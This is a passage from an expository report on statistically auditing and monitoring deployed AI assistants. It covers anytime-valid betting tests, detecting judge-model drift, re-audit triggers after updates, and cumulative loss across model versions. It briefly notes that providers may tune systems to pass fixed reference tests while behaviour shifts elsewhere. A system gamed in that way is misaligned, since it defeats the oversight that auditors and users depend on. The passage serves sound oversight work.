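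Their preference for procedures over numbers suits questions with no agreed measure, such as who bears the harm from a chatbot, but it suits the appliance company less well. A review panel can decide that 1% is the wrong limit, or that "unsafe" should include missing warnings, but it can't find out whether the assistant meets the limit without counting unsafe answers.

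## Monitoring continuously with valid error rates

If auditors count unsafe answers once a year, a fault can do harm for months before anyone sees it. The appliance company could instead have engineers grade 40 random conversations a day and keep a running total. But the error rates of the tests in the earlier examples hold only if auditors fix the sample size in advance and test once. If they test the running total every day and stop at the first bad result, they will fail a good assistant far more often than those error rates indicate.

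### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Suppose the true rate is exactly 1%. Every week, the auditors take all the conversations graded so far and test them against 1%, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. In the first week, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. By the second week the total has moved, and it may now be past the threshold even though it wasn't a week earlier. The auditors act on the first alarm they see, so each look adds to the chance of a wrong verdict. If the engineers grade the same number each week, the chances are roughly these:

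| Weekly looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Fifty tests on separate samples would give a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance grows more slowly here because successive totals share most of their data, but it keeps growing. Each time the total grows tenfold, nine tenths of the data is new, so the test has roughly another 5% chance of error. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, states the general result that anyone who keeps repeating a fixed-sample test on an endless stream will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model stays perfectly stable.

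Auditors who know that they will test 50 times can run each test at the 0.1% significance level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. This makes each test less sensitive, and the guarantee no longer holds if they continue past the fiftieth.

### A score that cannot grow on average

An anytime-valid test lets auditors check the results after every conversation and stop whenever they like. It works like a series of bets against the company's claim. The auditors start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 3 for each unsafe conversation and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for each safe one.

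These multipliers compare two assistants. One that fails 3% of the time produces unsafe conversations 3 times as often as one that fails 1% of the time, and safe ones 0.97/0.99 times as often. A high score therefore means that a rate of 3% fits the record much better than a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

so the score does not grow on average. At any lower rate, the average multiplier is below 1. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale.

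By Ville's inequality (1939), if a score starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot grow on average, its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the auditors raise the alarm when the score reaches 20.

To prove the 5% bound, suppose the auditors stop when the score first reaches 20, or after conversation *n* if it hasn't. Their average score on stopping is at most 1, because continuing never raises the expected score. Let *c* be the chance that the score reached 20. Those cases contribute at least 20*c* to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20*c* ≤ 1, and *c* is at most 5%. This holds for every *n*, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% even in an endless run.

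For the assistant at exactly 1%, the actual chance is about 3%. It is lower than the bound because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

| Conversations | Unsafe | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 20.3 | Yes |
| 50 | 0 | 0.36 | No |
| 50 | 2 | 3.4 | No |
| 230 | 7 | 23 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | No |

How soon does the alarm come if the assistant is bad? At a true rate of 3%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

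0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per conversation. The auditors need it to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 230 conversations. Allowing for the jump past 20, the average is nearer 260, or about a week at 40 a day.

If the auditors bet only on 3%, the score tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 1.8%, even when the company's claim is false. At a true rate of 1.5%, the chance of the alarm ever sounding is only about 30%. The auditors can reduce this problem by splitting their starting stake among bets on 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 5% and adding up the scores. The sum still can't grow on average if the claim is true, and it will eventually pass 20 at any true rate above about 1.25%.

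### Watching for a change

A long good record makes the test slow to detect a later rise in the rate. After 1,000 conversations at a rate of 0.6%, the score is typically around one millionth. If a new system prompt then raises the rate to 3%, the test will need about 1,300 more conversations to trigger the alarm.

They can avoid this by starting a new score at every conversation and adding all the scores together. After each conversation, they add 1 to the old total and multiply the result by the multiplier. Some of the scores will have started just before the change, so past good behaviour no longer counts against an alarm. But because the auditors keep placing new bets, a false alarm will come eventually, and the guarantee now limits only how often false alarms happen. If they raise the alarm at 10,000, an assistant that respects the limit will run for an average of at least 10,000 conversations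 before a false alarm, which is 250 days at 40 conversations a day. After a rise to 3%, the alarm will come within about 730 conversations on average.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to ungraded text. Before each new conversation, a program generates a hypothesis about how the stream has changed, for example that more customers now mention gas, and it can revise this hypothesis at every step. The score rises if the new conversation fits the hypothesis better than the average conversation in a calibration set from before the change. On three data sets, one of them from an AI tool that writes up medical consultations, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure at the same false-alarm level. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large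 calibration set, although 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the experiments.

Some changes are harmless, however. For example, users may ask more questions about gas without the rate of unsafe advice changing. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that harmless shifts should not trigger a warning, and it provides sequential tests of whether the error rate has risen significantly. These tests also work when the correct grades arrive late, such as when a company's engineers grade last week's conversations.

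### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives the auditors an interval after every conversation. With at least 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate, so the auditors can stop at any time and report the latest one.

To build one, the auditors run a separate score against every possible rate and drop a rate once its score reaches 20. The rates that remain form the interval. In a simple version, they split the stake for each score evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 100%. After *n* conversations with *k* failures, the score against a candidate rate is then

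1 / [(*n* + 1) × *P*(*k*)]

where *P*(*k*) is the chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* conversations at that rate. A candidate survives as long as (*n* + 1) × *P*(*k*) is above 0.05. If 0.6% of conversations turn out unsafe, the intervals compare as follows with those for a single look.

| Conversations | Unsafe | Single look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.2% to 1.3% | 0.06% to 2.2% |
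| 4,000 | 24 | 0.4% to 0.9% | 0.2% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.5% to 0.8% | 0.33% to 0.99% |

Auditors who want to look at every step need about 10,000 conversations to establish a claim that 4,000 would establish with one planned look. They can narrow this gap by betting only on plausible rates. If they spread the stake over rates from 0 to 5%, the upper end of the interval at 4,000 conversations falls to about 1.1%.

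In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human grades with many from another model, because human grades are expensive. They compute an anytime-valid lower bound on the running error rate and raise an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

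### Letting the auditor choose the next case

Auditors who see two bad answers about gas hobs will want to ask more questions on that topic. Many practitioners work this way, with as few as 10 to 50 cases, but ordinary tests don't give valid error rates when earlier results determine what to test next and when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting scores to provide valid error rates in this setting.

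One of the two hypotheses their method tests, the "model's null", is that every group of inputs above a certain size meets an accuracy target. At each step, the auditor picks a group that looks suspicious, draws a case from it at random and multiplies the score by a number that depends on the result. If every group meets the target, that multiplier averages at most 1 whichever group the auditor picks, so the auditor can use earlier results to choose groups without invalidating the guarantee. The test already described is the simplest version. With a target of 99% safe answers and a bet on 97%, it multiplies the score by 3 after an unsafe answer and by 0.97/0.99 after a safe one.

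The "auditor's null" states that the auditor's own strategy will settle on failing groups by the time it has examined a set number of cases, 40 in the main experiments. From then on, a second score measures the evidence against this hypothesis. The audit ends with a failure if the first score reaches 20 and with a pass if the second does. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the 5% error rate applies to both tests together. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before the set number of cases, because until then an auditor about to find a fault may have exactly the same record as one that will never find it.

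The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions to simulate a system that answered at least 85% correctly in biology and physics but did worse in chemistry. In the worst version, its accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%. One automated auditor updated its estimate of where the errors were after each case. It found the fault more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor given the fault's location in advance could establish the fault in 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a fault when the system had none.

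The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' housing, safety and drug use from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. When the target was set at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

The first experiment used artificial errors, and neither experiment involved a human auditor, so the gain in ordinary audits could be smaller. The more important result may be that auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty system. This was formally correct, since the system did pass those particular audits. But a pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists.

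An adaptive audit also can't establish the appliance company's claim, because cases chosen for looking dangerous don't show the average rate. If the auditors write the questions themselves, they may misjudge how often customers ask such questions, and so find a failing group that is smaller than the size they set.

### Telling a worse assistant from a changed judge

A monitor that runs every day usually gets most of its grades from a judge model. If the judge's developer updates it, the grades can change even if the assistant hasn't. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, lists a silent change of judge among its long-term risks. In its tests, a comparable change to the prompt or response format shifted the accuracy of one judge, OpenAI's o3, by about 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

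*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a way to separate the two kinds of drift. For the appliance assistant, engineers would grade 200 old conversations before monitoring starts, and the auditors would record how far the judge's grades differ from the engineers'. These conversations are the anchors, and both they and the engineers' grades stay fixed. For every five live conversations, the judge would also regrade one anchor chosen at random, and the auditors would use a separate betting score to test whether the gap between the judge and the engineers has changed.

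A faulty manual or a new system prompt can't alter an old conversation, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. But a changed judge also grades live conversations differently, so the main alarm may come before the anchor alarm. Li therefore adds a waiting period after the main alarm, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within the window, the auditors attribute the change to the judge. If no anchor alarm has come by the end of the window, they attribute it to the assistant.

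Li tested this on two existing collections of human-graded text, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with 60 runs of 1,200 items for each condition. In one experiment, Li switched the judge after 300 items from a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher grades. The table compares three tests on the same stream of anchor grades, with results for assistant answers first and summaries second.

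| Test | False alarms when nothing changed | Runs in which it detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated classical detector | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Anytime-valid test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The rolling z-test compares the latest stretch of grades with the baseline at the 5% level. It repeats this comparison after every new anchor, so it has a couple of hundred chances to raise a false alarm in a single run. In 16 of the 60 runs on assistant answers, it raised an alarm before the judge changed. Li calls this test the industry default but gives no survey to support that. The classical detector raised few false alarms, but Li had to set its threshold on 60 extra runs with no change, and it still missed most of the changes.

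The harder case is a judge that becomes stricter, because the assistant then appears to get worse. Li tested this by giving the judge a harsher prompt. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers and 5 of 120 on summaries. With a window of 300, those counts fell to 10 and 0. The number of anchors matters even more, and a company that saves money by using too few could end up repairing an assistant that works. In a test with an artificial shift, Li used only 50 anchors and regraded one for every 20 items. The method then made the same error in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

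The method has limits that Li mostly acknowledges. If the company revises its safety manual, the engineers have to grade the anchors again because their old grades no longer represent the right standard. A judge that changes only on questions about gas will barely move the average gap. If the judge and the assistant change together, the verdict is "judge", and a real decline in the assistant can stay hidden until the auditors set a new baseline. Li also inserted all the changes into existing data, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a live product.

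### Rival approaches to monitoring

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper argues that hospitals should monitor these tools by hypothesis testing. A hospital would first test whether its patients or their outcomes have changed since deployment, and then whether the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. It would also test whether errors have become concentrated among particular patients, which average accuracy can hide.

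| Approach | How it works | Advantage | Main objection from Dolin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis testing | Compares data from before and after deployment | Explicit error rates | Needs true outcomes, which are scarce |
| Online learning | Updates the model as new data arrive | Adapts at once | The model keeps changing, so nobody can reproduce or trace its errors |
| Bayesian change detection | Computes the probability that a change has occurred, and when | Expresses uncertainty directly | Needs reliable prior probabilities, and doesn't show where the change is |
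| Conformal prediction | Gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a stated rate | Few assumptions about the data | Assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant, and reacts only after predictions worsen |

The objection to online learning is convincing for audits. If a model retrains itself every night, the previous day's test no longer applies, and the model may learn from noise and get worse with nobody watching. But online learning is a way to respond to a change, so a hospital could use it alongside a test of the retrained model.

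Dolin and colleagues make a weaker case against the other two rivals. They fault conformal prediction for assuming exchangeability (that any ordering of the data is equally likely), but the tests they recommend make the stronger assumption that the data within each period are independent draws from a single distribution. They also don't compare the four approaches experimentally. The tests they tabulate, such as the *t*-test, are designed for a single look at the data, so a hospital that ran one every week would have the false-alarm problem described above. They mention sequential and anytime-valid methods, which seem better for continuous monitoring.

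Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude large language models, so their argument doesn't settle the question for chatbots. The appliance company can still follow their main principle by choosing an error rate in advance and using a method that keeps to it.

### What the guarantees assume

Ville's inequality applies only to a score that meets its conditions. For the assistant, this means that the next graded conversation must have at most a 1% chance of counting as unsafe, whatever has happened so far. Real conversations can break this condition while the average rate stays at 1%. If a faulty manual page always misleads three customers in a row, one such cluster multiplies the score by 27, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm rises from about 3% to about 25%.

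Such dependence is normal in chatbots. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) notes that users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and tools create feedback loops. She would therefore model whole histories of interaction instead of isolated pairs of question and answer. If the appliance auditors can wait until the end of a month, they have an easier solution. They can draw conversations at random from that month's complete list, returning each one before the next draw. The chance that each draw is unsafe then equals the month's true unsafe rate, regardless of the order in which customers wrote.

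Wrong grades do more damage. The judge model in the earlier example flags 80% of unsafe conversations and 1% of safe ones, so if the assistant's true rate is 0.8%, the judge will flag 1.6% of its conversations. If the company computes the score directly from those flags, an assistant that respects the limit has about a 50% chance of eventually setting off the alarm. Missed unsafe conversations delay a deserved alarm. If engineers miss one in three, an assistant with a true rate of 3% appears to have a rate of 2%, and the average wait rises from about 260 conversations to more than 1,500. The auditors should therefore correct for the judge's errors before they compute the score.

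Monitors that look for change also need a sound baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a decline that begins with the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period, so the monitor's baseline already includes it. In one replay of recorded sessions, the best of the calibrated detectors caught only 6.7% of the changes. Detectors tuned on GPT-4o-mini also failed on two other models. One detector caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on the first model and 1 of 18 on the second. The test against 1% avoids the baseline problem because its limit doesn't come from the assistant's past behaviour.

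As in the dispute over COMPAS, the verdict also depends on the definition of failure, and a valid error rate doesn't protect against a poor definition. If failure means contradicting the manual, an appliance assistant that leaves out half of the warnings could keep a low score for years. If the auditors change the definition, they have to start a new score, since the old one tested a different claim. Xie similarly notes that when an alarm reflects a real change in the system, the old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt.

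The log must also be complete. If the company's software loses half of the unsafe conversations before they reach the log, an assistant with a true rate of 3% will appear to have a rate of about 1.5%, and the alarm will sound only about three times in ten. More data won't reveal the loss. Vadlamani and colleagues include logging mechanisms in what an operational audit should examine. Each week, the appliance auditors can repeat their earlier check by holding their own conversations with the assistant, including some that provoke unsafe answers, and looking for them in the log.

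## Deciding when an update or the passage of time calls for a new audit

Monitoring can reveal that the assistant has become worse, but customers also need to know how long they can rely on the last audit when monitoring finds no problem. If the auditors publish their conclusion in January and the company rewrites the system prompt in March, the conclusion may no longer apply. The auditors should therefore state in January what would make it out of date.

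### Conclusions that expire

Auditors can list the conditions under which their conclusion holds and withdraw it as soon as one of them fails, or they can set a date on which it expires even if nothing seems to have changed. Brundage and colleagues call the first approach live certification. They propose that each certificate include the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the system, along with criteria for which changes require a new evaluation.

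A condition is useful only if somebody can tell when it has failed. "The assistant remains broadly similar" would never lead to a withdrawal, because the company could always argue that it still holds. The appliance auditors could use conditions like these:

| Validity condition | Who checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt, filter settings and manuals have the same hashes as in the audit | Software on the company's servers, every hour | The auditors suspend the conclusion and compare the old and new versions |
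| Daily test prompts show no change in the developer's model | The auditors' software | The same |
| Gas appliances make up at most 10% of questions (the claim fails at about 12%) | The company, every month | The auditors reweight their results |
| The running score against the 1% claim stays below 20 | The engineers who grade conversations | The auditors withdraw the conclusion and investigate |

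When a condition fails, the rate of unsafe advice becomes an assumed property again. The claim may still be true, so unless there is evidence of a fault, the auditors should announce that they have suspended their conclusion without implying that the assistant is unsafe.

An expiry date covers changes that no condition detects. Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes at 189 endpoints over four months, or about one per endpoint every 20 months. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance that an endpoint has not changed after *t* months is e^(−*t*/20). That is 95% after one month, 86% after three and 55% after a year. Some of the suspected changes may have been harmless or false alarms, and the figures leave out the company's own changes to its prompt and manuals. Even so, a year looks like a long validity period for a conclusion about behaviour if nobody is checking the conditions.

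Automatic withdrawal can also discourage fixes. If the company finds an error in a gas cooker's manual, correcting it changes the hash and suspends the certificate, so a manager might delay the correction until after a sales campaign. The auditors could let urgent safety fixes go live immediately and mark the conclusion as under review for a week. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, and warn auditors against overreacting.

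Other industries offer precedents. Organisations certified for information security must keep their controls working continuously, and an aviation company that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval. But AI systems may change far more often than products in those industries, sometimes gradually, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should require a new certificate.

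### Three cadences

Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks, depending on how quickly the thing being checked changes. Periodic checks of matters such as governance and security would take place once or twice a year. After a training run, a release or a serious incident, auditors would review whether the company applied its controls and made sound decisions about risk. Continuous monitoring would alert auditors when the system's behaviour or configuration departs from its certified settings.

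The harm a mistake could cause matters as well as the pace of change. The gas section of the appliance company's manuals might change only once every two years, but a mistake there could kill someone, so an engineer should check every edit. Besides pace, Brundage and colleagues consider the effect on risk, the remaining uncertainty and the audit's intended level of assurance.

One lead auditor would be responsible for combining the evidence. Otherwise, the people who review governance might learn that engineers can skip approval for urgent fixes, while the people who monitor the assistant still assume that a manager has approved every change.

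### What counts as a material change

A review after "major" changes requires a definition of major. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules use terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely tie them to behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, mainly for further training. A new system prompt involves no training, so it would never reach that threshold, however much it changed the system's answers. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

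| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a dangerous capability appears | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a review of the provider's status under the EU's AI Act |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Updated documentation |
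| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval source, routing rule, tool, inference budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Logged disclosure within a fixed period |

One change can trigger several requirements. If the appliance company sends evening traffic to a cheaper model, it has to disclose the new routing rule even if nobody notices a difference. If the cheaper model also refuses far fewer dangerous requests, the change calls for a full re-evaluation.

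The component trigger needs no numerical threshold, but trivial edits set it off as well as serious ones. The other two triggers need thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall do not specify because setting them depends on judgements about which behaviours matter.

Sampling error makes the choice harder. Suppose the company grades 4,000 conversations before each update and 4,000 after it, and recalls the auditors if the measured rate of unsafe advice has risen by at least 0.2 percentage points. When the true rate stays at 0.6%, about 14% of updates will still trigger an audit. With one update a week, that is about seven needless audits a year. Raising the threshold to 0.4 points reduces this to fewer than one a year, but the company will then miss almost half of the updates that raise the true rate to 1%.

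Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that providers may game fixed tests by tuning a system to keep its behavior steady on the reference prompts while it changes elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, would reduce the problem but not remove it. They expect providers to resist the proposal because of its cost and the extra scrutiny.

### How small losses add up

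Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if the company applies it to one update at a time. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, and the company accepts any update that is at most 0.5 percentage points worse than the version it replaces. Ten updates that each pass can reduce accuracy to 90%.

This worst case occurs only if every update is worse than the last, since any improvements would partly offset the losses. But a company that moves to a slightly cheaper model every quarter has a reason to use the whole allowance each time.

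A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each approved treatment becomes the standard for the next, quality can decline step by step, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only algorithms that stayed fixed. It was proposing to let manufacturers agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then update without asking again, but it had not specified how the procedure should decide which updates to accept.

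Feng and colleagues start from a common rule. Let *m*ₖ be the system's score on measure *k*, with higher scores better, and let εₖ be the permitted loss. An update is acceptable if

*m*ₖ(new) ≥ *m*ₖ(old) − εₖ for every measure, and *m*ₖ(new) > *m*ₖ(old) for at least one.

The second condition does not prevent bio-creep. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, identified 87% of the scans with a suspected blockage and correctly cleared 89% of the others. Suppose each of ten updates raised the first figure by 0.1 percentage points and lowered the second by 0.5. Every update would be acceptable with a margin of 0.5 points, but after all ten the program would be at 88% and 84%.

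A candidate can be tested against the current version or against the first approved version. The table applies both policies to an imaginary series of candidates for the appliance assistant, assuming a margin of 0.5 points and no sampling error.

| Version | Correct answers | Against the current version | Against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | Starting point | Starting point |
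| 2 | 94.6% | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 94.2% | Accept | Reject |
| 4 | 97.0% | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | 94.6% | Reject | Accept |

A fixed reference stops the slow decline at version 3 but lets the company lose the gains of version 4. If the company instead compared each candidate with the best version so far, it would reject both version 3 and version 5. In practice, the best measured score is probably partly due to luck, so this policy would be a little too strict.

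A model that auditors use as a fixed reference can also become unavailable. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service Bedrock listed it until September. Auditors using it as their reference would have had to move to another host and check that the model behaved the same way there.

As in other repeated testing, errors build up under both policies. If each bad update has a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 independent bad updates is 64%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, simple policies like these often led to bio-creep. They therefore designed two other policies that limit bad approvals over the whole series, partly by alpha-investing, in which good outcomes increase the error allowance for later tests. These policies greatly reduced bio-creep and still approved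 most of the improvements that the simple ones did.

The guarantee applies when the patient population and data source stay constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that it no longer holds if the data change, which is likely over the life of a medical product.

### Grading only the disagreements

Comparing every update with an old version is expensive if experts have to grade thousands of cases. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) reduces the cost by having experts grade only the cases on which the two versions differ. The method suits systems that make definite decisions, such as the appliance company's filter, which either allows an answer or blocks it.

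Suppose the company wants to replace the filter and will tolerate an error rate up to 0.5 points higher. It runs both filters on the same live answers, though only the old one affects customers. Whenever both make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. If Δ is that difference and ρ is the share of cases on which they disagree, then

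|Δ| ≤ ρ.

Sometimes the filters disagree so rarely that no grading is needed. If they disagree on 10 of 10,000 answers, the simple confidence sequence described earlier puts ρ below about 0.3%. Even if the new filter were wrong in every disagreement, its error rate would have risen by less than 0.5 points.

If the two filters disagree on 200 of the 10,000 answers, the engineers grade some or all of those 200. If the new filter was wrong in 120 and the old one in 80, the new filter's error rate is about 40/10,000, or 0.4 percentage points, higher. If the engineers grade only a random half, each graded case counts twice. A judge model can help choose the cases, but the choice must not depend on the outcome, so the engineers can't add a case because a customer complained about it.

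An anytime-valid confidence sequence tracks the difference as the grades arrive. The company accepts the update once the whole interval lies below 0.5 points and rejects it once the whole interval lies above zero.

When both versions are run on all the traffic, the number of grades needed is roughly proportional to ρ²/ε², where ρ is the rate at which the versions disagree and ε is the tolerated loss. Otherwise, it is proportional to ρ/ε². If the versions disagree 2% of the time, the method therefore needs about a fiftieth as many grades as it would without running both on all the traffic. Balachandran also proves that no method with the same guarantee could do much better.

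The tests covered 715 pairs of old and new classifiers, plus 70 pairs of small language models trained to classify text. In the main tests with a tolerance of one point, 56% of harmless updates passed without grading. Harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 grades, compared with 2,906 when engineers graded all sampled cases. The method caught 651 of 660 updates that lost at least two points and raised no false alarms.

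Compressing the classifiers' weights to 8 or 4 bits had almost no effect on accuracy, but another way of making the classifiers smaller lowered it by a median of 14 points. Both changes save money, and an engineer might assume that both are safe. The kind of change is therefore a poor guide to whether a changed component needs a new audit.

For a series of updates, Balachandran divides the permitted chance of a false verdict. If the total is 5% and the shares fall as 1/*k*², update *k* gets

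δₖ = 5% × 6/(π²*k*²).

The first update gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. The number of grades needed rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of 1/δₖ, so the tenth audit needs about 2.3 times as many as the first.

With this schedule, there is a 95% probability that no audit in the series gives a false verdict. Balachandran writes that the schedule rules out bio-creep, but ten correct verdicts of "less than 0.5 points worse" still allow a total loss of almost 5 points. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the method tends to report a regression first when an update uses up more than half of the tolerance, but the schedule doesn't guarantee this.

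To keep the total loss over ten updates below 0.5 points, the auditors could allow each update a tenth of that tolerance, but each audit would then need about 100 times as many grades. They could instead use the method to compare each candidate with the first version, which would measure the total loss directly. If disagreement with the first version had grown from 2% to 10%, that comparison would need about 25 times as many grades, still fewer than dividing the tolerance would require.

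### Checking that a change stayed where it belongs

A useful update should change some decisions, so a low overall disagreement rate between the old and new versions is sometimes the wrong goal. Regulators have begun to accept changes that developers declare in advance. The EU's AI Act exempts some of these changes from a new assessment, and the FDA accepts plans for future modifications. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to check whether an update affected only the declared area.

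Suppose the appliance company wants to improve how the assistant decides which gas problems need a technician. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the company defines the area, here questions about gas appliances, and publishes a hash of the definition so that it can't redraw the boundary later.
2. It trains the new version.
3. It runs the old and new versions on fresh questions outside the area and counts how often the decision changes. Usama and Qadir call this rate leakage.
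4. It issues a certificate once an anytime-valid upper bound on leakage falls below a tolerance set in advance, such as 2%.

The test only checks whether the answers changed, so nobody has to grade them. If no decisions change, 172 questions are enough to certify leakage below 2% at the 5% error level. The company also has to report how much of its traffic the area covers, since an area that included every question would have no leakage.

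Checking the data repeatedly can make the third step unreliable. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with exactly 2% leakage, which should be certified at most 5% of the time. They wrongly certified 33% of these updates when they recalculated an ordinary upper bound after every five questions, compared with 0.05% and 3.3% when they used two anytime-valid tests.

Real leakage appeared on multiple-choice questions when the open model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical questions. The training changed 22.1% of its answers inside the declared area and 9.9% outside it. Outside the area, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed no problem.

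Another update taught the model to file science and technology news under business. The training examples always listed the categories in the same order, and the model partly learned to prefer the letter C, even on questions unrelated to news. It changed 21.8% of its answers outside the area the update targeted.

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by adding a training penalty whenever the new model's answer probabilities moved away from the old model's on ordinary ungraded questions. With the strongest penalty they tried, leakage fell to 1.4% for the medical update and 1.1% for the news update. The model kept the full change to news filing but lost part of its small medical gain.

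The certificate doesn't show that a change was an improvement, and an average can hide serious damage. One update that taught a model new "facts" had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed about 90% of the model's answers to closely related questions. The appliance company should therefore set separate limits for electricity and water.

Over a series of updates, the share of decisions outside all the declared areas that differ from the original version's is at most the sum of the individual leakage rates. With 5% leakage per update, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits how much could have changed. Comparing the latest version directly with the original is again more informative. After four updates with the penalty, 4.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the declared areas had changed. The direct comparison gave an upper bound of 5.2%, while adding up the four certificates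 gave 12.0%. The declared areas also accumulate, so a company that declares a new product range each month will eventually have few questions left outside them.

Neither certificate covers the assistant's written advice. Balachandran excludes open-ended answers that a judge has to assess. Usama and Qadir tried to include them, but processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat responses. As a result, no update could earn a certificate, even with a tolerance of 10%.

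### Fairness across updates

Fairness can also change when a company replaces a model, even if accuracy stays the same. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study how auditors can identify replacements that leave a measured property unchanged. Their main example is statistical parity, the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

μ = |P(favourable | group 0) − P(favourable | group 1)|.

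If the appliance assistant offers a free repair visit to 30% of men and 24% of women, the gap is 6 percentage points. The company gives the auditors a random sample of these decisions and describes the class of models it might switch to. The auditors estimate the gap and look for models in that class that would preserve it. Ajarra and Basu call the set of models that would do so the prospect class. A weak audit has to find one of these models, and a strong audit has to find them all.

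Yan and Zhang's earlier approach prevented manipulation by forbidding the company to change its decisions on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this leaves almost no room for real updates. Their method allows larger changes and doesn't require auditors to know what kind of model the company used before. They prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class of models, but not for every infinite one.

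If the company stays within a correctly identified prospect class, small changes in the gap can't accumulate, because every model in the class must match the original value. But the original 6-point gap may itself be unfair, and staying in the class preserves it. The company could also cut the offers to 10% of men and 4% of women, or reverse which group it favours, without changing the size of the gap. The auditors should therefore record the rate for each group as well.

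| Method | What it assumes | Does it prevent cumulative loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the current version | Representative test data | No |
| Comparison with the first version | The first version is still available | Yes, relative to that version, apart from testing errors, but later gains can disappear |
| Error-controlled approval by Feng and colleagues | The population and data source stay constant | It greatly reduced the loss in simulations |
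| Grading disagreements (Balachandran) | Definite decisions, fresh traffic that stays stable during the audit, and case selection that ignores outcomes | Only if the auditors keep a fixed reference or divide the tolerated loss |
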